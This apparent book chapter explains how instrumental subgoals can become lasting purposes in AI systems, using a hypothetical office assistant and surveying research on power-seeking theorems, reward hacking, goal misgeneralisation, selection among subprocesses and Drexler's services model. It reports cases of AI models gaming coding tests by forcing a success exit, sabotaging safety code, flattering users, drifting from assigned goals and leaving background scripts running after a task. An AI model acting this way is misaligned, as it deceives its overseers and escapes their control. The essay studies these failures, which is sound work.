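The office example uses one known goal. To reason about goals in general, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that obtains the most reward possible after discounting.

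Suppose a planner comes to a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, in which the assistant is off. The right branch leads to a choice between three end states in which the assistant is still running. The planner stays in whichever end state it reaches, and it gives the distant future so much weight that only that state's reward matters.

If the four end-state rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, whatever the distribution's shape. Three of the four states are on the right branch, so the best one is there with probability 3/4. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the end states, and 18 of them put the highest reward on the right.

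Turner and colleagues proved far more general results of this kind. If one part of a world contains a copy of the options in another part, plus others, then optimal policies go to the larger part for most reward functions. This arrangement is common where someone can shut the agent down, because an agent that is off has no other options. The tendency depends on the agent looking ahead. With γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts, and if those rewards also come from the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be best.

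They also define a state's power as the agent's average ability to get reward from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the greatest discounted reward the agent can obtain starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state has a power of 1/2 if the agent can never leave it, 2/3 if the agent can choose between two places to stay, and 3/4 if it can choose among three. Turner and colleagues prefer this measure to empowerment, which is based on how much actions affect later observations, because they think their measure gives more intuitive results in some cases.

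A wider permission can add options in this way. However, the theorem covers how many ways of distributing rewards favour the larger branch, not which goals the office assistant has. Designers can choose a reward function that does not favour the larger branch. For example, if the function gives 1 for "accounts filed and system off" and 0 for everything else, the left branch is certain to be best.

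The theorem also does not describe trained systems. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory to policies that fall short of optimal by at most a set amount, ε. But nobody can calculate an optimal policy for a real office, so nobody can check whether the assistant is within ε of it. A trained planner might never notice the larger branch, or might have learned from thousands of examples to stop when the work is done.

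### Useful to have, costly to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power, resources and technology would be useful to have and the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow might find a billion dollars useful, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not start by gathering resources, since that would delay the milk.

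In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates the same two claims. He challenges the argument from instrumental convergence that it is difficult to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. A list of goals that power would help with establishes only the first claim. In the office example, the gain of 15 shows that computing time is useful, but whether the planner will rent it depends on how that gain compares with the cost.

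Some people reply that acquiring resources will have much smaller drawbacks for a very capable system. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer when we know nothing about those desires, but we know a good deal about the office assistant's. If its goal concerns only the accounts, the office's money matters to the planner only when it affects the accounts. The planner may therefore give almost no weight to spending that is expensive for the office.

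Gallow also tests the second claim mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires sampled at random from all possible desires. Each possible world has the same expected value for her, higher and lower values are equally likely, and how much she desires one world is independent of how much she desires another. In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is acquiring a resource.

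This is compatible with the 3/4 in the fork example, because the right branch there leads to a further choice. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that give Sia more choices later. He denies that this is the same as a bias towards survival, resources or power, although they may coincide in particular decisions. He also lets Sia care about the route as well as the destination, which he considers more realistic. For example, a system that values calculating the digits of π might not stop to acquire anything. If the planner at the fork cared mainly about which branch it took, and was equally likely to favour either, the 3/4 probability would fall towards 1/2.

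Gallow finds that when Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. He measures this by the square root of the sum of an act's squared outcome probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss. If Sia's desires are normally distributed, the value of an act with a higher figure varies more around the average, so the act is more often the best option and also more often the worst. In his example with three acts, the probabilities of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias may work against self-improvement, because Sia would not know what she would choose afterwards.

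Gallow does find one of Bostrom's subgoals, a bias towards keeping her present desires, but even that is disputed. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, which is that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The calculations above assume the simplest account, on which an action promotes a goal by making success more probable.

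Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to existential catastrophe. The prediction that the office assistant will form new subgoals is much more modest, and it does not assume that the assistant's desires are random. Gallow acknowledges, before setting the point aside, that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to have some arbitrary desire. If we know the assigned task, the available actions and their drawbacks, we can work out which subgoals would serve the task. Here, Gallow's objection is mainly a reason to include the drawbacks.

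### When only the planner looks ahead

Suppose that only the planner in the office assistant compares possible futures. The searcher answers the query it receives, and the coder writes the program that the planner requests. Like an agent with γ = 0, neither gives any weight to what it might be able to do later, so the argument doesn't imply that the searcher will seek disk space for itself. But the planner can instruct the other parts, so its subgoals can lead to more copies of the searcher, new scripts from the coder and extra jobs in the scheduler.

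For the same reason, the planner's real permissions include those of every part it can direct. The office may give the planner no authority to spend money but let the coder run any program. If a program can log in to the bank's website, the planner has a way to spend money through the coder. But a scheduler that accepts jobs only from staff adds nothing to the planner's options, no matter what the scheduler can run.

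Dividing the work can also hide costs from the part that makes the decision. If the planner has no data on the cost of computing time, it will treat the time as free. It will then rent time at a cost of 20 for a gain of 15, leaving the office worse off by 5. As with the unread storage bill, missing information is enough to explain the harm.

The planner's horizon may be much shorter than the assistant's time in service. A planner that judges each request separately will count the gain of 15 once and refuse the payment of 40, even if the assistant is used for years. A planner whose goal covers all the office's future requests would count the gain repeatedly, and it could learn from its memory that the same job comes back every month. More memory would then make acquisition more attractive even if the payment stayed at 40. The same records would not change n for a planner that judges each request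 separately.

If other parts also begin to plan, their decisions can conflict. Omohundro remarked that an agent made of many components often acts irrationally as a whole because two or more locally rational parts conflict. Suppose success is worth 100, and the coder and the searcher can each spend 10 on a resource that would, on its own, raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.75. Each calculates a net gain of 5 and buys. Together, the two purchases raise the chance only to 0.78, so the assistant pays 20 for a gain of 18. A single planner that considered both purchases would make only one.

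A single planner can still lose control of a subgoal by delegating it. When the planner schedules an hourly backup, it gives the scheduler a command and a time. Unless it also provides a stopping condition, the scheduler cannot detect when the backups are no longer worth running.

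## How a subgoal can become a lasting purpose

A planner that makes hourly backups while preparing accounts will cancel them once the accounts are filed, if it keeps recalculating their value. The backups can become a lasting purpose only if something keeps them going without that calculation. Training can do this by giving the model a habit of making backups. Storage can do it because a saved note or scheduled job remains after the task that created it ends. Selection can do it if the processes that spread most easily become the most common, whether or not they are still useful.

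*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) uses "intrinsification", a term from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, to mean an AI system's adoption of an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective. The evidence that subgoals can become lasting is most direct for storage, where researchers have observed it in running agents. The evidence for training comes mainly from laboratories, but also from at least one widely used product. For selection among subprocesses, the evidence so far consists of arithmetic and a few toy cases.

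### Training rewards whatever accompanied success

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to do more of whatever came before a high reward. The reward doesn't depend on why the attempt succeeded. Suppose a developer trains the assistant's planner on 1,000 simulated bookkeeping jobs, with a reward of 1 each time the accounts are correct. A disk fails in every job, so only a planner that makes backups succeeds. One planner might make backups to protect the accounts. Another might also do the accounts, but make backups even when the accounts didn't need them. Both would score 1,000, so nothing in the training favours either.

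Suppose that in 20 of the jobs no disk fails and backups use up the money for the tax tables. The planner that treats backups as a means skips them in those jobs and still scores 1,000. The other planner makes them anyway and scores 980, so only those 20 jobs can distinguish the two planners.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a particularly worrying form of this problem. Training searches a model's possible settings for one that scores well, and it might find a model that also searches, by comparing plans against an internal standard. They called such a model a mesa-optimiser and its standard the mesa-objective. Because the score depends only on behaviour, the mesa-objective can differ from what the developers wanted as long as both lead to the same behaviour in training. They compared this to evolution,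 which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced people with many other aims.

A mesa-optimiser would meet Minsky's condition for having a goal, because it contains the standard it applies to its plans. Hubinger and colleagues argued that mesa-optimisers were possible, but did not show that any existing system was one.

A system can show this mismatch in its behaviour without running an internal search. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often ignoring the coin. The reward was correct because it depended only on the coin, but in training, reaching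 the coin had always meant reaching the far right. Moving the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing a subgoal that outlasts its use. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so every key was worth fetching. In test mazes with more keys than chests, the agent went on collecting keys it could not use. It could see the maze, but it had never encountered a worthless key in training. By the harm test, this is a small lasting purpose, because collecting spare keys took time away from opening chests.

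### When the reward itself is wrong

In those games the reward measured what the designers wanted, which is often not true for language models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where x is a request, y is the model's output, r* is the value the developers want and r̃ is the reward that training uses. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the model towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r*. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is that this happens because a single number has to stand for truthfulness, safety, tone and much else, so very different outputs receive the same score. If a checker looks only at the final answer, a valid proof and a fabricated one can both get full marks.

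In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users usually approve of good answers, but a model can also get approval by agreeing with the user.

A model that flatters has learned one bad habit, but a broader purpose would have to appear in other situations too. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks they chose from Anthropic's training where cheating was possible. One cheat was to end the program with a success code before the tests could fail.

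At the point in training when the model learned to cheat, its scores rose on all the researchers' measures of misconduct, although the training had not rewarded any of that other misconduct. It attempted sabotage in 12% of runs when working on the code of a safety research project. Safety training on ordinary conversations then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

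In the same study, what spread from rewarded cheating to other tasks depended on whether the model had learned the cheating as a violation. The researchers repeated the training with an instruction that made cheating acceptable in that setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Since the reward and the cheating were the same, this result counts against the simplest explanation, that rewarding a cheat creates a purpose of cheating.

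*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with this remedy. The study used GPT-4.1 models trained on examples of insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Earlier work had found that such an instruction during training reduced misconduct on standard tests. Misconduct returned when the test prompt recalled the training, for instance by stating that the model writes insecure code. Such prompts did not produce misconduct in the original model or in one trained on secure code. The study's models learned from examples rather than reward, so Anthropic's remedy may not fail in the same way, but if it did, standard tests alone could miss it.

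In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) object that studies such as Anthropic's rely on closed models and report few training details. They trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy simulated users. Half the users gave ratings that roughly matched their real interests, and the other half rewarded short-sighted encouragement. One trained model answered "Go for it!" when an aspiring fashion model asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin.

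The researchers measured how much more harmful the models' answers were for users who rewarded encouragement. This gap was narrower in larger models when they acted as life coaches (rank correlation −0.84), but wider when they acted as general advisers (+0.81) or answered political questions (+0.72). The reward did not force models to give harmful answers, because safe answers could also earn high ratings, and the larger life coaches tended to give safe ones.

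If training had given the planner a habit of making backups, the completion test would probably show it still making them in April, and the office would have no scheduled job or note to delete. The result of the instruction test is harder to predict, because language models also learn to follow instructions, so the planner might stop when told to. The studies above mostly measure whether learned behaviour appears in new situations. To show that a model has a lasting purpose, someone would also have to tell it to stop, or block its usual route, and see whether it found another way to do the same thing.

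### Notes, schedules and jobs that stay behind

The backups can continue even if training has left no such habit, because the planner's February command to the scheduler is stored with no end date. The reason for the command is only in the planner's working notes, which the system clears when the task ends.

The backups continue in all three tests because the scheduler receives no information about the new rule on client data or the state of the budget. But the job is an ordinary timer, so it will not search for another provider if someone closes the storage account.

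A stored sentence can have a larger effect because a planner may act on it. Suppose the planner also saved the note "Client files must always have a copy off site". In May it begins an unrelated task, finds the note among its standing information, and learns that the storage account has closed, so it opens an account with another provider. The assistant is now working around an obstacle for a task that ended in March, because the note didn't include "until 31 March". In van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model of agency, this is a loop in which an agent's history influences its goals and those goals then influence its history.

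Researchers have observed the simpler version, a job that nobody stops, in running agents. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with agents that ran around the clock. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, a command line, a scheduler and messaging accounts. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped.

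The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch for the file going out of date. Ash started two background scripts that ran in endless loops, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed hard-to-stop processes and wasted resources as problems, but left the two scripts running. In another trial, an agent created a scheduled job to check for a second agent's messages indefinitely.

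Ash may have followed the request to watch the file literally, since that request, unlike the one that ended properly, did not include a stopping point. Shapira and colleagues were trying to provoke failures and did not estimate how often they occur. They also found that the agents rarely used scheduling to act on their own unless someone told them to. The trial is good evidence that subprocesses outlast their tasks in working systems, but nobody tested whether Ash would restore the scripts if someone deleted them.

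### Learning the wrong lesson from a memory

Stored experience can cause the same mistake as training, without changing the model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback. The agent begins to offer refunds that nobody has requested, although refunds were a means of resolving complaints and there is no complaint to resolve.

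Shao and colleagues built 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. In a medical case, the agent reassured someone with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The models made no such choices without the record. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, the figure measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often such records arise.

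In another experiment, a coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of programming tasks. Before saving them, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and produced harmful code for 0.6%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%. This shows that stored advice on one task can weaken behaviour that developers wanted on every task, though weaker refusals are not a new purpose.

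### Agents that should have gone back to their real goal

Arike and colleagues came closer to testing whether a subgoal outlasts its use. They had language-model agents manage a simulated investment fund whose final goal was to minimise carbon emissions. The agents first had to pursue profit as a means to that goal, until the fund reached a set size ($5 billion in one example). They were then supposed to return to the final goal, which included selling their high-emission stocks. The researchers measured the agents' behaviour over the next ten steps and compared it with runs that had no profit phase.

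One score measured drift in new purchases, and another measured failure to sell old holdings. If high-emission stocks made up 30% of the final portfolio, compared with 5% in the run without a profit phase, the failure-to-sell score would be 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Arike and colleagues tested four models released in 2024 with 20 random seeds. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, and it showed only slight failures to sell even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. In general, the agents were worse at selling old holdings than at choosing new ones.

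To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agents' past responses with random strings, the agents did worse as the number of these strings grew. This suggests that agents tend to repeat the pattern of their own past responses, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

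Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a similar test on newer models, this time with low emissions as the means and profit as the final goal. Most of the models recognised when the means was no longer needed. They did worse when they continued a record written by GPT-4o mini, taking over ten steps after the change. With the longer, 32-step record, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten more steps. The others generally put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones.

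Menon and colleagues also ran a version of the instruction test in which they replaced the goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of an agent's record) halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new one, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually did. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

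Some of the failures came from unclear instructions. In a related test, GPT-5-mini returned fully to the assigned goal once the prompt stated that existing holdings counted as part of the budget. Keeping an old investment is also weaker evidence of a purpose than buying more, because it takes no effort. In the office, the most likely equivalent is an assistant that follows the new rule for new files in April but leaves the old copies and the storage subscription in place.

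### Selection among subprocesses

A subprocess can become common without anyone wanting it, including the planner. Suppose the planner gets instructions for its searchers by copying old ones from the shared memory. One version contains a line that saves an extra copy after some jobs, so the planner comes across it more often. On average, each copy of this variant produces 1.1 copies for the next round, compared with 1.0 for the others. If the variant's initial share is p₀, its share after t rounds is

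p_t = p₀ × 1.1^t / (p₀ × 1.1^t + 1 − p₀).

A variant with a 10% copying advantage per round grows from 1% of the population to about 54% in 50 rounds, because its ratio to the other variants grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Removing a fixed fraction of the variant's copies each round slows its spread. Removing one in eleven, or about 9%, cancels its advantage, since 1.1 × 10/11 = 1.

| Share of the variant's copies removed each round | Start | 25 rounds | 50 rounds | 75 rounds |
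|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 54% | 93% |
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| About 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The office has to remove copies of the variant specifically, because deleting 9% of all instructions at random would reduce the total but leave the shares the same on average. The calculation also assumes that every copy keeps the extra line and that the advantage stays constant. A variant that starts as a single copy could easily disappear by chance in the first few rounds.

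EURISKO, a 1980s program that altered its own problem-solving rules, produced a small real example. The program scored each rule's worth partly by the discoveries it had contributed to, and one new rule soon had almost the highest possible score. Douglas Lenat, who created EURISKO, found that this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. The rule gained credit for other rules' work this way, although nobody had designed it to.

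The ecologist Thomas Ray set up a fuller process of selection in Tierra, a simulated world he described in 1991. Short programs copied themselves in a shared memory with occasional errors, and when the memory filled up, the system removed mainly older and faulty programs. Ray started with one program 80 instructions long. Soon, programs of 45 instructions appeared that had lost their copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. These parasites took up less space and copied faster, but they needed hosts nearby. Some hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, and new parasites evolved that got around it.

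When a purpose arises through selection, the tests apply to a population of processes rather than to a single one. In the office, the completion test would check whether the variant keeps spreading after the accounts are done. Instructing the planner would have no effect if the searchers were making the extra copies, and harm to the budget would matter only if it changed which instructions got copied. The population can get around an obstacle without any member planning it, as the parasites in Tierra did. But the copies must differ from one another for this to happen. If they are all identical, the office can search for the extra line and delete every copy.

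### Does competition make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, extended this reasoning to the whole AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, some inheritance, and differences in how successfully variants spread. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three conditions, because developers build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that do well. He expected competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. Such systems would be "selfish" in the biological sense of spreading at others' expense, which does not require a selfish motive.

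Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development has so far been more like domestication. People choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient, harmless ones, as breeders chose tame animals. Boudry and Friederich think even a ruthless market might not favour selfishness. But they agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision.

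Hendrycks's strongest response is that competition limits people's choices, because a cautious company may lose to a rival with a faster and less careful system. This would weaken human control over selection, but it would not determine which traits spread. That depends on what the people or programs doing the copying can observe, as it did for the hyperagents. For example, if customers leave a company whose assistant wastes their money, competition reduces the waste, but it may persist if they cannot see it.

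Measurements from working systems could help settle this, but few exist so far. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list bad dispositions arising from competition as a risk. They recommend simulating selection pressures and studying how well the simulations match real deployments.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, go further and describe a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous but useful tool stays in an agent's library through all later generations. They also warn that judging versions only by task performance may eliminate the safer ones. The ratchet does not always hold, because staff can delete a tool and a system can replace one, as ELITE did with its faulty editing function.

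Lin and colleagues tested whether hostile content survives in Hermes, an open-source framework in which agents update themselves. The payloads from all 40 attacks they tried persisted. This is strong evidence that hostile content can be stored, but it does not show one tool displacing another. For threats that need no attacker, such as unsafe tools and the loss of safety tools, they cite work including a study by Shao and colleagues, who found that agents created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. A flawed tool can spread through reuse, but selection would also require agents to reuse it more often than a sound tool for the same job.

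## Whether a collection of services can have goals of its own

Selection can push a population of subprocesses towards an outcome that none of them pursues. The parts of a modular system might also produce such an outcome by interacting, even if each does exactly what its designers asked. Eric Drexler has made the most detailed case that a modular system need not be a single agent with an overall purpose. His critics reply that either the parts will be too weak to compete or at least one of them will already be a dangerous agent.

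### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A translation service, for example, turns a sentence into another language and is then finished. A fixed list of services would never amount to general intelligence, because new tasks keep coming up. Drexler therefore treats developing new services as another service.

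Suppose the office needs to run a payroll, which none of the assistant's five parts can do. One service collects the requirements from the manager. Others design a payroll service, write the code, check it for mistakes and test it against last year's payslips. The resulting service cannot build other services, and none of the development services had to change itself to produce it. If somebody wants better development services, other development services can build them, so Drexler calls the regress of services building services "loopy, not infinite".

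He also gives a practical reason to keep development separate from use. A thousand self-driving cars collect experience a thousand times faster than one car, and a central developer can combine that experience and test an upgrade before any car receives it. ELITE, with its closed improvement procedure, is closer to this arrangement than the hyperagents, which edit their own editing procedure.

An earlier report, Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, compared two routes by which very capable AI might develop.

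| Path to unsafe agents | Path to low-risk tools |
|---|---|
| Unguided, open-ended self-improvement produces a superintelligent system | Measured, repeatable improvement produces superintelligent learners that contain very little knowledge |
| The system gains broad knowledge of the world | Developers teach the learners specialised knowledge |
| It forms explicit, long-range goals | The resulting systems look for solutions to the problems they receive |
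| It plans action on a global scale | They compute with the resources assigned to them |
| It carries out its plans by effective means | They finish by delivering answers |

The office assistant doesn't fit neatly in either column. Its language model contained broad knowledge of the world before the office bought it, but the assistant mostly responds to requests with answers. In 2019, Drexler was less concerned about broad knowledge than his earlier table suggests. A system can need broad knowledge for a narrow task, as a translation system needs knowledge of sport, law and chemistry to translate well.

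Language models have since supported part of Drexler's picture, because developers adapt general models to narrow roles, such as the assistant's searcher. But he had also argued that putting every ability into one system would add complexity for no clear benefit, and a single language model can now translate, write code and plan. He has accepted that this significantly undercuts his argument, though not decisively, and that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought.

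### Why a group need not maximise anything

Some writers on AI safety assumed that a system made of rational agents would behave as one large rational agent. They relied on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent with consistent preferences chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Drexler points out that the theorem implies little about a single agent, because an agent that never does anything satisfies it, as does one that acts only once.

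The theorem implies even less about a group. Suppose the planner, the coder and the searcher vote on three ways of preparing the accounts. The planner ranks them A, B, C, the coder B, C, A, and the searcher C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each one's ranking is consistent, but no utility function fits the group, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

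Drexler adds that a client can talk to one member of a group without the others, or have one member criticise another's proposal. Treating the group as a single agent ignores both possibilities. He also lists conditions that make it harder for members to collude against the client, including large numbers of members, different histories and objectives, and one-off decisions that other members cannot observe. The office assistant meets few of these conditions, since it has only five parts, which share a memory and may all run on the same language model.

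These arguments refute the claim that a group of rational parts must be a single maximiser. The group could still have a goal in a weaker sense, as an outcome that its behaviour keeps tending towards. If the three parts that disagree about A, B and C all preferred more storage to less, the assistant would keep acquiring storage even though no utility function describes all its choices.

Drexler expects something similar on a larger scale. Useful services stay in operation and attract money and computing time, while security services protect them from tampering and development services improve the technology. The whole system therefore moves towards most of the subgoals on Bostrom's list, even if every task in it is limited. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. He compares the system to the world economy, which accumulates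 resources without having a will.

Drexler denies that a system with tropisms is equivalent to an agent with a will, though he allows that the comparison may be useful. This disagreement is partly about words. If "purpose" is defined by behaviour, a strong enough tropism is a purpose. For instance, when one supplier of computer chips closes, buyers turn to others, so the economy's demand for chips is still met without anyone planning for the economy as a whole.

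Drexler writes that linked services could develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and that the conditions for avoiding such behaviour need further study. He had already warned in 2015 that people could build risky systems from safe components. He therefore answers "no" only to whether a collection of services must become an agent, and leaves open whether one could.

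### Abilities and goals that belong to the group

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI lists unanticipated interactions between modular systems as one route to agent-like behaviour, though it isn't the route he gives the most weight. In their 2025 report on multi-agent risks, Hammond and colleagues distinguish between two things that might emerge this way in a group of systems, a capability that no member has and a goal that no member was given.

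The example of a myopic actor and a passive critic is about capability. The actor chooses whichever option has the highest score now, without considering the future. The critic estimates how well each option will turn out in the long run, but it cannot act. Suppose the assistant can type in the January bank statement by hand, which takes 20 minutes, or spend 60 minutes on a script that reduces the job to 5 minutes in each later month. An actor that counts only today's minutes will type the statement in. If its scores come from a critic that adds up the minutes for the whole year, it compares 12 × 20 = 240 minutes of typing with 60 + 11 × 5 = 115 minutes for the script, and chooses the script.

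The pair plans a year ahead, although one part has no foresight and the other never acts. This matters because the argument about instrumental subgoals applies only to systems that look ahead. Checking each part separately for foresight and the ability to act would miss that the pair plans. Drexler's own proposals have a similar structure, since he suggests building active services from passive ones that predict outcomes and whether people would approve of those outcomes.

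The pair still has an assigned purpose, because the critic scores options by how much time they save on the office's work. If training had taught the critic to give high scores to anything that saved more files, the pair would try to save more files. Changing the critic would change what the whole system does, even though the critic itself never acts.

A group can reach an outcome that none of its members has in mind. Termites build a mound and repair it after damage, though no termite has a plan of it. Each one responds to conditions close to it, such as the material that others have left there. An observer who predicts that the colony will repair a broken wall will usually be right, even without tracking individual termites.

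Hammond and colleagues also use moderation bots as an example, and a simple hypothetical case can show how a similar gap might arise in software. Suppose one bot hides posts that many users report, another slows down heated threads, and a third recommends posts that attract few complaints. Each task is ordinary, but together the bots might keep a discussion site free of unpopular opinions, even when people express those opinions in new ways. Nobody asked for that outcome, and reading any one bot's instructions would not reveal it.

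Erik Miehling and colleagues at IBM argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (March 2025) that developers underestimate such effects because they focus on individual models. They say a system has "functional agency" if it acts towards an objective, models how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that model changes. A group can divide these abilities among its members. In the office, the coder acts, the memory records what worked, and the planner changes its methods when the records change.

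They describe several ways in which interaction could make simple agents more capable together. Acting on the world improves an agent's predictions and lets it discover causes by changing one thing and seeing what follows. Other agents can also show it where its knowledge is unreliable. These mechanisms are plausible, and most have parallels in research on animals and people. They explain how a group could become better at pursuing an objective, but they explain much less about how it would acquire one that nobody had assigned.

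### Whether one part will contain the whole problem

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the services model for trying to go around the alignment problem instead of solving it. That problem is how to make an AI's purposes match what people want. He expected that either the separate services would lack "the heart of intelligence" and not matter much, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem. He also expected that somebody would build an undivided system first, and that it would become dangerous before people with limited services could do anything about it.

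Soares wrote this as a reply to an "imaginary" Drexler, warning that he might be misrepresenting the real one and that he was summarising his views, not arguing for them in full. The reply misses that Drexler's 2019 report allows individual services to be superintelligent but limits the scope and duration of their tasks and the resources available. Drexler relies on Bostrom's own claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which implies that a very intelligent system could have the goal of translating one sentence.

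The dispute is about whether developers can keep a highly capable part on a limited task. Bostrom's claim implies that such a part is possible, but not that training will produce one. The agents that ran past the coin and collected useless keys are a reason to doubt that it will, since their designers had also specified a limited task.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) identifies the overseer, the person or system that combines the services for each new task, as the part most likely to cause trouble. In the office assistant, this is the planner. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow complicated plans for a long time. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that bounded services could make up the overseer too, which would leave them disagreeing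 about how well such an arrangement would perform.

Ngo doubts that a collection of services would perform well enough, because many tasks are hard to split into separate parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service for understanding an idea and another for writing an essay would share that work. He accepts that a capable system may be modular inside, but he objects to requiring modules whose roles people can specify or understand, since training had often produced better arrangements than human designers had. He also argues that if many services need the same abilities, merging the services will be more efficient.

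Language models are evidence for his point about merging, since the assistant's planner, coder and searcher may be the same model with different instructions. They are less clearly evidence against division of labour, because the coding agents in the self-rewriting experiments improved by adding separate tools, memory files and checking steps around one model, and people could read what each addition did.

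There is also an economic argument that users will want agents even if separate services have advantages. Suppose the manager spends five minutes approving each of the assistant's 60 payments a month and has rejected one in the past year. Approval takes five hours a month and rarely changes anything, so the office has a reason to drop it. Ngo makes the same argument about a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. Companies would remove such people and combine the separate services into one system, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

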